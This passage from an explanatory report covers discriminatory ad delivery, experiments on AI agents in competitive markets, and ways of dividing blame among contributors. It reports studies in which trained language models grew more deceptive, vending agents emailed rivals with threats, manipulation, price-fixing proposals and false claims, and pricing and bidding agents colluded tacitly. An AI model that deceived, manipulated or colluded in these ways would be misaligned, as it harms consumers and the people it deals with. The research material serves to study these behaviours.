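Two European equality bodies found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February that Meta had discriminated by sex, and France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, found indirect discrimination later that year. The campaign group Global Witness ran test ads and then brought both complaints with women's organizations. Neither finding is binding in the way a court judgment is.

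Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, so a complainant does not have to prove that anyone meant to exclude women. The warehouse platform could not defend itself just by saying that it applied the same formula to every ad.

In the United States, platforms have relied on Section 230, a law that protects them from liability for what others publish. Ali and colleagues argued in 2019 that this defense might fail where the platform itself decides who sees an ad. A California appeals court accepted a version of that argument in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) and let a suit over insurance ads proceed. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, filed in Washington, D.C., in February 2025, a civil rights group alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users.

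### The platform's defense

Facebook has said it aims to show people the ads most relevant to them. In one lawsuit it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." A platform can also point to competing advertisers' bids, which it does not set.

The relevance defense is partly right. If men and women respond to an ad at different rates, showing it equally to both will produce fewer responses for the same number of views, even with perfect predictions. Corpus and Koenecke accept this. But a prediction about clicks doesn't measure who would want the job or do it well. The test with invisible photographs also shows that some of Facebook's skew came from software analyzing a picture rather than from viewers' reactions. The predictions may also confirm themselves, because women who never see an ad can't show that they would have clicked.

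The budget test suggests that competition has a real effect, but the job ads show that it was not the only cause. VRS changed who saw an ad by adjusting bids, without requiring any rival to bid differently. Competition may therefore explain why a job ad loses its auctions for women, but that does not mean the platform was unable to change the result.

### Other remedies and who pays for them

Ali and colleagues suggest, as one option, that platforms switch off predictions for job, housing and credit ads. In the warehouse case, if the agent then bought views at one price for everyone, the shortfall would be the 10 points that the rivals' bids produce alone. To remove those 10 points, the platform would have to shield job ads from ordinary competition, for example by showing them to a random sample of the people the employer targeted or by moving them to a separate listings page. Rivals would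 lose some views, and a listings page reaches only people who go looking for a job.

Dwork and Ilvento propose a simple mechanism called RandomizeThenClassify, in which the platform first picks a category at random and then lets only that category's advertisers decide whether to show an ad. If jobs and household goods each get half of the openings, Ann and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.4, compared with 0.32 for Ann and 0.64 for Ben before. But more openings go unfilled. If Ann and Ben have one opening each, the expected total number of ads they see falls from 1.76 to 1.2.

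Some such loss may be unavoidable. When advertisers compete more for some users than for others, no mechanism can guarantee both fairness within every category and a good overall result for users, according to *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020). In some constructed examples, requiring fairness in each category leaves every user worse off. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) introduced the alternative, which lets users choose a few categories that matter to them and requires fairness among the ads within each category. This would help Ann only if she thought to choose jobs.

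Splitting the budget is easier to explain. Imana and colleagues ran separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, dividing $20 equally among them. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Employers cannot split the budget this way where platforms bar them from targeting by race or gender, but the platform could do it for them.

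The agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study could split its budget, because the rules against demographic targeting do not cover ads for business advice. It faced another difficulty, which was that Google does not know every user's gender and does not let advertisers target the unknown group separately. Corpus and Koenecke suspected that this group included more poor and non-binary people, so they did not want to leave it out. For six weeks they ran some campaigns aimed at men or women alone and others that added the unknown users to one sex. These are the results for the click-maximizing version:

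| Campaigns | Men's share of spending | Men's share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Original, everyone together | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| One sex plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| One sex only | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Equal spending did not produce equal views, because women cost more to reach. The split that included unknown users changed men's share of views by an amount well within the margin of error. Targeting one sex at a time had a larger effect but was the most expensive option, and in the conversion-maximizing version it pushed men's share past half, from 48.6% to 52.6%. The original campaign and the split also ran at different times of year, so some of the difference may be seasonal.

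Advertisers need not bear all of these costs. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could absorb some of them by changing how it scores or prices ads for housing, jobs and credit. They also suggest requiring that any correction show the ad at least as many times as before, which would guard against leveling down. The warehouse employer's ad could then reach more women without losing views overall.

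## Measuring how competition and market rules change AI agents

The ad audits took rivals' bids as given, but competition and market rules may also change how software bids or sells. To measure this, an experimenter keeps the model and its instructions the same and changes only the market. She might add a seller, change what the winner of an auction pays, or tell bidders more about the result. As with a replay, she runs each version many times and compares the averages.

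This comparison misses the effect that competition can have on training. A company may train its model to beat competitors, in which case the market has changed the model before deployment. The effects of competition during training and after deployment therefore need separate tests.

### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effect of training. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for election candidates, and social media posts about news events. The procedure was the same for each task:

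1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of them chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict their comments.
4. The trained model wrote messages about 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked them for harmful content.

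They report gains of 6.3% in sales, 4.9% in votes and 7.5% in social media engagement. These are percentage points above an even split, so the best sales model's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The harms reported beside these gains are relative increases, and most began from low rates:

| Harm | Model and training | Before | After | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
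| Deceptive marketing | Llama, choices and comments | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, choices only | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen, choices only | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, choices and comments | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior | Qwen, choices and comments | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

Some of the headline pairs of gains and harms combine results from different models or training methods. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% increase in deceptive marketing, not the headline 14.0%. The 4.9-point gain in votes also came from Llama, but the election harms came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model.

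The evidence is weakest for sales. An increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024, and GPT-4o's three checks of the untrained model's pitches varied by more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. Qwen's social media disinformation rose much more clearly, from about 17 posts to 49, although the instructions told the model to stay truthful. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Deceptive marketing and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

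Training produced these changes, and the model never had to respond to a competitor. During training, the audience chose between two drafts by the same model. Some of the change may have come from the extra training itself, regardless of what the audience preferred. El and Zou can't rule this out because they compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other. Training another copy on randomly picked drafts would show how much the audience's choices contributed.

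### Emails between rival vending businesses

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, usually four AI agents compete for the same customers, each running a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The agents set their own prices and can send one another emails, money and goods. Andon Labs instructs them to run the business profitably but doesn't mention honesty or collusion.

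In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs involving 13 models. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning each contained a threat, manipulation, an attempt to coordinate retail prices, or a false factual claim. Every run had at least one misaligned email. In one such email, an agent suggested that its rivals join it in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

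The classification had three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted each email by its content, with the names of the sender's and recipient's models hidden.
2. Claude listed the factual claims in the email, and an ordinary program checked them against the simulator's records. A materially false claim made the email misaligned, whatever Claude had decided in the first stage.
3. Claude read a summary of the sender's reasoning for signs of intent.

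About 65% of the misaligned emails were classified that way because of false claims, many of them about past payments. The senders could have looked up all of those payments, and in 73% of cases they had read the bank record within the previous simulated day. Yet the third stage confirmed intent in none of the 131 false-claim emails for which reasoning was available. "Misaligned" therefore covers careless mistakes as well as possible lies. Without the false claims, the misalignment rate is 4.4%.

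The classifier also missed some cases. In a sample of 50 emails labelled by one researcher, its first stage caught only four of the seven the researcher considered misaligned. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with judges from Google and OpenAI, the overall rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

They then looked for conditions that made a misaligned email more likely. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails from the other agent had been misaligned, and 1.58 times as high if the sender's stock was in its lowest quarter. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of a misaligned email would otherwise be 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.65 gives a chance of about 15.5%, not 16.5%, and multiplying them by 1.58 gives about 14.9%.

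The result for earlier misconduct is better supported than the one for low stock. It remained at 1.42 when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, so differences between agents do not fully explain it. The result for low stock fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with the other two judges, and both estimates are compatible with no effect.

Li and colleagues claim that these conditions are associated with misaligned emails, not that they cause them. Suppose a delivery goes missing and both agents misstate who paid for it. The first false email would predict the second, but the missing delivery could have caused both.

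They also compared competitive runs with runs in which each model operated alone. Across 12 models, average profit was $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without. This profit comparison can't show whether competition made the agents less honest with their rivals, because an agent operating alone has no rivals to email.

### An experiment that would isolate the market's effect

To test whether rivalry causes misaligned emails, an experimenter could put the same four agents into two versions of the simulation. In one, they would share all the customers, as they do now. In the other, each would have a quarter of the customers to itself, so one agent's prices could not affect another's sales. In both versions, the agents could email and trade, and they would have the same instructions, starting money and suppliers. The experimenter would assign runs to the versions at random and hide the version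 from whoever classified the emails.

She should compare whole runs, because emails within a run influence one another. The 2,583 emails in the Arena study came from only 20 separate runs, which is partly why the margin of error on the 12.6% extends from 8.9% to 16.6%. She should also report the number of misaligned emails per run as well as their share of all emails, since competition may change how many emails agents send. She should not adjust the results for stock levels. Competition might lead to misconduct by leaving agents short of stock, and an adjustment would remove that part of the effect.

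An experimenter could use replays to test the two conditions that Li and colleagues identified. She would start from a saved state, randomly send either an honest or a false version of the same email, and compare the replies. To test the effect of low stock, she would delay some deliveries at random.

She could also run both versions with a model trained to win customers and one without that training. Suppose 2% of emails are misaligned with neither training nor rivalry, 4% with training alone, 3% with rivalry alone and 9% with both. Training alone adds 2 percentage points and rivalry alone adds 1, but together they add 7. The extra 4 points arise only from the combination, as did some of the shortfall in the warehouse case.

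### When the auction rule changes the bids

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports a simpler experiment that does isolate a market rule. Two identical bidding programs competed for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and each pair met in a million auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction.

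In a single auction, if each bidder bid optimally against the other, both would bid 0.95 under either rule. In second-price auctions, the programs settled on that bid, and the seller's revenue averaged 0.95. In first-price auctions, they settled on much lower bids, and revenue averaged 0.24, even though they could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. The auction rule caused this difference in revenue, since nothing else differed.

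The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-run profit from each possible bid b. A program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random. After each auction, it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × (profit + γ × highest Q)

Here α is the weight on new experience, set at 0.05, and γ is the weight on future profit, set at 0.99. In a first-price auction, low bids can survive in this way:

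1. Both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.35.
2. One happens to try 0.35 and wins every auction, earning 0.65 each time, so it switches to that bid.
3. The other keeps losing. It tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35 and wins half the time again.
4. Each now averages only 0.325. The estimate for 0.35 falls, and the first program still has a high estimate for 0.30 from before, so it goes back to the lower bid.
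5. If the other program also tries a lower bid around then, both settle at 0.30 again.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, so it gains nothing by bidding lower. If the rival bids 0.30, the winner pays 0.30 whether it bid 0.35 or 0.95. Bids drift upward until both programs bid 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. When they started both programs at low bids, the second-price bidders still climbed to the top bids, which rules out a failure to discover collusion as the cause. Limiting random trials to neighboring bids made little difference. But when they added an artificial pull toward lower bids, the second-price bidders also tended to settle below the competitive level, which supports the explanation.

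Banchio and Skrzypacz then told the programs in first-price auctions the lowest bid that would have won each auction. A program could now update its estimate of what every bid would earn, including bids it had not made. Once its rival moved to 0.35, it could calculate that 0.30 would earn nothing. Collusion disappeared, and bids rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to first-price rules. But the simulated programs also had to learn differently to use the information, so disclosure alone might not have the same effect. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with a memory of past bids could even use the information to take turns winning.

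Results from language models justify that caution. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran first-price auctions between two GPT-4 bidders, which learned the lowest winning bid after each round. When told in their instructions that lower bids mean higher profits, the bidders often bid well below the item's value and kept an average profit of 11.5% of that value. When told that higher bids win more often, their average profit was 0.6%. Disclosing the lowest winning bid therefore did not prevent low bids, and the deployer's wording had a large effect.

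These experiments also show that applying a different auction rule to recorded bids can mislead investigators of a real auction. Suppose two programs have learned to bid 0.25 under first-price rules, and an investigator recalculates their recorded auctions under second-price rules. The price is still 0.25 because the bids are equal, so the rule seems to make no difference. But programs that had learned under second-price rules would have bid 0.95. The same problem would arise in the warehouse case if someone used the rivals' recorded bids to estimate the effect of a different platform rule. Investigators need to give the bidding agents time to adapt to the new rule before measuring its effect.

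### Sellers that keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning programs acting as sellers also learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The high prices lasted because the programs punished undercutting by cutting prices for a while before gradually returning to the high price. The programs in the auction experiment could not do this because they kept no record of earlier bids.

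Q-learning needs long training, which makes it less practical for many sellers. Fish and colleagues therefore put language models in the same kind of market. Two GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds for products that cost $1 each to make. The competitive price was $1.47, and a single owner of both businesses would have charged $1.92. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

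Both sets of instructions tested produced prices above the competitive level. One reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and prices averaged $1.69. The other told them to avoid actions that "undermine profitability," and prices were higher, sometimes above $1.92. With those instructions, the newer GPT-5.2 averaged $1.79. Because the wording changed while the market stayed the same, the difference between the two sets of prices measures the effect of the deployer's settings.

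To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. When they used a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by about 4 cents, so erasing the notes cannot explain both changes. The agents' written concerns about a price war were therefore part of the reason prices stayed high.

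### Mixed groups of sellers

Most of these experiments paired identical agents, and real competitors often use different ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the agents differ. They began with a simple model of when a high price can last. Let C be a seller's profit per round when both sellers keep prices high, D its profit when it alone undercuts, and N its profit when both compete. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. If undercutting leads to competition forever after, a seller will keep its price high only if

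δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With profits of 4, 5 and 3 for C, D and N, the threshold is 0.5. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to end the arrangement. If the rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

When the rival notices half the time, the threshold rises to about 0.67, so sellers with less data about each other should find it harder to keep prices high.

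Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, without telling them the theory. Each result below is an average of ten runs:

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with current profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
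| One patient agent and a Q-learning program still learning | $1.58* | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program with learning switched off | $1.51* | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51* | 3% |

*Prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, so this is the average of the lowest price in the final round.

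Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, as the theory predicted. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also weakened it, although the theory did not cover that case. A difference in model size had almost no effect on prices. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow.

The figures for larger groups understate collusion because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers would lower the competitive price, to about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five under the demand formula and settings they describe. The observed prices are then about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level, instead of 36%, 11% and 3%. The gap was therefore largest with three sellers, about the same with four as with two, and smallest with five.

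### How far the results apply to real markets

A simulation can show what causes an outcome in its own market, because the experimenter controls everything else. Whether the same cause operates in a real market depends on how similar the two markets are. The auction result came from two identical programs that always placed the same value on the item. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* describes the result more narrowly, as evidence about specific versions of matching Q-learning agents. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an outside bidder that bid at random, the programs mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have earned them more. Outside competition therefore reduced their gains from collusion.

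An advertiser that enters 10,000 auctions a day would reach a million in 100 days, but its rivals, budget and customers are less likely to stay the same for that long.

Companies have already begun to use generative AI pricing tools. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among them. But Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced much public data. They point to Assad and colleagues' 2024 study of German gas stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it. That fits the finding that mixed groups collude less. The study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because stations chose whether to use the software.

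Part of the result in *Moloch's Bargain* also held with human raters, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. But the raters only read descriptions and never received a product, so they could not discover a false claim and return the item or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might penalize invented claims, which could make a model trained on their choices more honest.

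The best evidence would come from a platform that tested two rules in real auctions, assigning them at random to whole markets that share few bidders. Otherwise, bidding software would apply what it learned under one rule to auctions under the other. The platform would also have to wait for bids to settle before comparing results.

Someone investigating a single harm rarely has that option. If she can obtain the original versions and settings of the agents involved, she can run them under both rules and estimate how much the rule contributed. A simulation with other agents can show only that the rule could have had such an effect.

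## Dividing a joint outcome among its contributors

The skewed model (M), the agency's settings (C) and the rivals' higher bids for women (R) all contributed to the warehouse ad's 30-point shortfall. Rivals' bids alone would have produced 10 of those points. The other 20 arise only when at least two of the factors are present, so dividing them requires a rule, and different rules give different answers. The calculations below apply several rules to the table of eight cases drawn up when defining the outcome.

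### Removing a factor, or adding it alone

The simplest rule, tried earlier, removes one factor at a time. Its figures add up to more than the whole shortfall because it counts joint effects more than once. For example, it assigns the full 12 points that M and C produce together to each of them.

Adding each factor alone to a market with none of them gives 0 points for M, 0 for C and 10 for R. This rule ignores the factors' joint effects, so it leaves 20 points unassigned.

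A regulator can still use the removal figures to see what each party could have prevented if everyone else had carried on as before.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise in 1953. Let the factors join one at a time, and record how much the shortfall rises as each arrives. Then average over every possible order. Three factors have six orders:

| Order of joining | M adds | C adds | R adds |
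|---|---|---|---|
| M, C, R | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| M, R, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, M, R | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| C, R, M | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| R, M, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| R, C, M | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 6.67 | 9.67 | 13.67 |

Every row adds up to 30, so the averages do too. In general, if v(S) is the outcome when only the factors in S are present, and there are n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

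where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S.

A shortcut for finding the Shapley values in the warehouse case is to split each term of its equation, S = 10R + 12MC + 6CR + 2MCR, equally among the factors in that term. M gets half of 12 and a third of 2, which is 6.67.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a proof by the economist Peyton Young that only this rule has three properties at once: the shares add up to the whole, contributors with identical effects get identical shares, and a contributor's share depends only on what it adds to each combination. These properties are good reasons to use the rule, but the equal split is still a convention, because no measurement could show that M deserves exactly half of the 12 points it produced with C.

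### The Banzhaf index

John Banzhaf developed his index in the 1960s to measure voting power. It averages each factor's contribution over combinations of the other factors instead of over orders. M adds 0, 12, 0 or 14 points to the four possible combinations of the other two factors, an average of 6.5. C adds an average of 9.5 points and R adds 13.5.

| Method | M | C | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
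| Remove one factor | 14 | 20 | 18 | 52 |
| Add one factor alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 9.67 | 13.67 | 30 |
| Banzhaf index | 6.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 29.5 |

The total is half a point short because the Banzhaf index gives each factor a quarter of the term 2MCR instead of a third. In other cases the total is too high.

### When the outcome is yes or no

If the complaint is only that the shortfall reached 10 points, responsibility can be measured by how close each cause came to being decisive, as Chockler and Halpern (2004) do in *Responsibility and Blame*. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5,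 each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

In the warehouse case, R becomes decisive if either M or C is removed, and M and C each become decisive if R is removed. Each of the three needs only one change to become decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) applies the Shapley value to yes-or-no outcomes instead. R brings the shortfall to 10 in four of the six orders, and M and C do so in one order each, so R's share is 4/6 and M and C have 1/6 each.

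The results differ because Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the smallest set of changes that involves a factor. Preventing the harm would have required removing either R and M or R and C. Each factor belongs to at least one of these pairs, so all three score the same, although R belongs to both. Baier and colleagues object that this ignores R's greater power over the result. They also point out that their own shares have no meaning outside a single case. A decisive voter in the 6–5 election would get a Shapley share of 1/6 because six people were equally decisive, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree gives 1/6 to a voter who was far from decisive.

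Moving the threshold changes both measures:

| Harm begins at a shortfall of | Degree of responsibility (M, C, R) | Shapley share (M, C, R) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 4/6 |
| Above 10, up to 12 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 |
| Above 12, up to 16 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Above 16, up to 30 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The rows span 10, 2, 4 and 14 points. Multiplying M's Shapley share in each row by the row's length and adding the products gives 6.67 again. Dividing the measured shortfall is therefore equivalent to averaging over every possible threshold, so an investigator who is free to divide it doesn't have to defend a particular threshold.

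The two approaches also disagree about backup causes. In the earlier example, a shoe ad beat the job ad, and a bank's ad would have won if the shoe seller had stayed out. Chockler and Halpern's method can single out the shoe seller, provided the model records which ad appeared. Baier and colleagues give the shoe seller and the bank half each. They argue that only a party able to choose should make a difference to responsibility, and nobody chose that the bank's ad would not appear. If two assassins fire at once, they say, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. That argument is persuasive for assassins, who both meant to kill, but it is a poor way to identify what displaced the job ad, which was the shoe ad.

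### Agents that make many decisions

Agents that work together over many steps need a measure of what went wrong overall. In Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's account, J(π) is the total reward a team can expect if its agents follow the policies π, with later rewards counting for less. The team's inefficiency is

Δ = J(π*) − J(π)

where π* is the best set of policies the team could have followed. For a smaller group S, Δ_S is the most that S could have gained by changing its own policies while everyone else kept theirs. The task is to divide Δ.

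Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several rules, including a new one called average participation. For each possible group, this rule takes the loss the group could have avoided and splits it equally among the members who would have helped avoid it. It then averages the shares over all groups. In the warehouse case, it gives M 7.0 points, C 7.9 and R 8.3, and leaves 6.9 of the 30 unassigned.

| Property wanted | Remove one | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
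|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds the loss | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the loss | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |
| Symmetry: equal contributors get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance: an agent that never matters gets none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance monotonicity: improving the team's result never raises an agent's blame | Yes | No | No | Weaker form |

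The last property matters if an operator will use the scores to reward or retrain agents. The Shapley value can violate it. In an example with two warehouse robots, moving a heavy crate is worth 10 and needs both robots, while moving a small parcel is worth 2 and needs only robot A. Robot B always stands idle.

| What robot A does | Team earns | Loss | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
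| Waits at the crate | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Carries the parcel | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

When A carries the parcel instead of waiting at the crate, the team's result improves, but the Shapley value raises A's blame from 1 to 4. This happens because the Shapley value averages in cases where B also acts differently. If B had helped, waiting at the crate would have been A's best choice, so waiting receives little blame. Carrying the parcel receives more because it would have wasted B's help, even though B was never going to help. Average participation instead lowers A's blame from 2.3 to 1.3 when A switches to the parcel.

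Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. They also saw this conflict in a simulation where one agent steered and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent relied on a model of how the first would behave. It performed best when that model was accurate, but neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf index gave it the least blame in that case.

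In another test, four agents failed because too few of them chose a certain action. When any one agent could have fixed the problem by changing its action, the removal rule assigned each agent the whole loss, for a total of 400%. When two agents had to change together, the removal rule assigned no blame to anyone, while the Banzhaf index assigned a total of 150% of the loss.

### Uncertain evidence

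An investigator rarely knows exactly how each agent would have behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard they call Blackstone consistency, which requires that no agent get more blame because the investigator is unsure of the facts. It is named after the English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. The investigator satisfies it by calculating each agent's blame under every plausible version of events and keeping the lowest figure.

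Suppose the shortfall with C and R but without M, 16 points in the table, could be anything from 12 to 20. M's Shapley share then lies between 5.33 and 8, C's between 9 and 10.33, and R's between 13 and 14.33. The cautious shares are 5.33, 9 and 13, which leaves 2.67 points unassigned.

In the simulations, working from a single best estimate typically blamed agents too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. The cautious method never blamed them too much, but it assigned less blame as the evidence got worse. That seems right for accusing a company, but it is less suitable for compensating a victim, who would bear whatever the investigator leaves unassigned.

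### Backup plans

The same research group's 2022 work on actual causes, which took account of what each agent knew when it acted, also covers agents with a backup plan. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have tried again a minute later if the first attempt had not happened. To save the victim, someone would have to change the first action and block the second. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure adapted to sequences of actions gives this assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the first attempt, compared with 1 for an assassin with no backup plan.

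Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this with the formula

responsibility of agent i = Σ b꜀ (m꜀ / k꜀) / Σ b꜀

The sum runs over all the actual causes of the outcome. For each cause c, m꜀ is the number of agent i's actions in it, and k꜀ is the total number of actions in it plus any actions by other agents that the test has to hold fixed. Because k꜀ leaves out the agent's own backup actions, both assassins now get 1. The assessor chooses the weights b꜀, so the result again depends on judgment.

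The formula also uses every cause, not just the one that makes the agent look most responsible. In simulated card games with 12 actions each, most games had at least 13 actual causes, so using only one would ignore at least 12 in most games. Bidding software also has backup plans, and a rival's agent that raises its bid whenever it loses should not get a smaller share of the harm for being more persistent.

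### Effects that pass through other agents

An action often changes an outcome by changing what others do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate that part of the effect from the rest. In their simulation, an AI assistant recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. In one case the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, it would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. They divide that effect by comparing three situations:

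1. What happened: the treatment failed, so the probability of success is 0.
2. The treatment at step 10 stays the same, but the AI and the clinician act from then on as they would have after an override. The probability of success is about 0.374.
3. The clinician overrides the AI, and the patient's condition changes as well. The probability is 0.82.

45.6% of the effect passes through later decisions, and the remaining 54.4% through the patient's condition. The order of the comparison matters, because measuring each part separately against what happened may not give figures that add up to the whole, for the same reason that M, C and R could not simply be added one at a time.

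They then use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the AI's later decisions and the clinician's. They suggest removing the AI's part if the clinician could not have been expected to predict how the AI would respond. This leaves the clinician with 73.5% of the blame. Across 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have rescued a failed treatment, the separate effects of the two decision-makers differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%, so they needed some rule for dividing the joint effect.

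A second simulation shows that the score can miss indirect influence. A language model planned deliveries and told two software agents where to go. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the planner changed its instructions. It still scored zero because it had no direct influence on the deliveries, and the agent that followed the new instructions got the whole score. A deployer that acts only through instructions to a bidding agent could also score zero. An investigator should therefore treat the agent and whoever directs it as one party, or test the instructions separately by replay.

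The method also requires assumptions about unobserved chance events, because several causal models can fit the same data. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions often fail in practice and suggest calculating upper and lower bounds instead.

### Responsibility when outcomes are a matter of chance

The snowy junction described earlier, where two self-driving cars crashed because neither braked, had 0.88 of responsibility to divide. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value for this. If only car 1 fails to brake, car 2 tries to stop and the probability of a crash is 0.6. If only car 2 fails to brake, it is 0.2. If both brake, it is 0.12. The shares are

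car 1: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 gets more because its brakes were more likely to work, so its failure to use them cost more.

This calculation assumes that everyone outside the group under examination does whatever would make the harm least likely. It is fair to expect this of drivers at a junction. In the warehouse case, though, the calculation would measure the rivals' share by comparing their bids with a world in which they stop competing for women altogether, which nobody expects a shoe seller to do.

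Mu and Najib also state that a party's share cannot fall when the outcome is widened, as long as the wider outcome is avoidable. The warehouse figures are a counterexample. Lowering the shortfall threshold from 20 points to 10 widens the outcome, and both outcomes are avoidable, but M's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6. In their proof, Mu and Najib assume that a party's Shapley value rises whenever the harm becomes more likely for every group. The value can fall if the change raises another party's contribution more, as it raises R's here.

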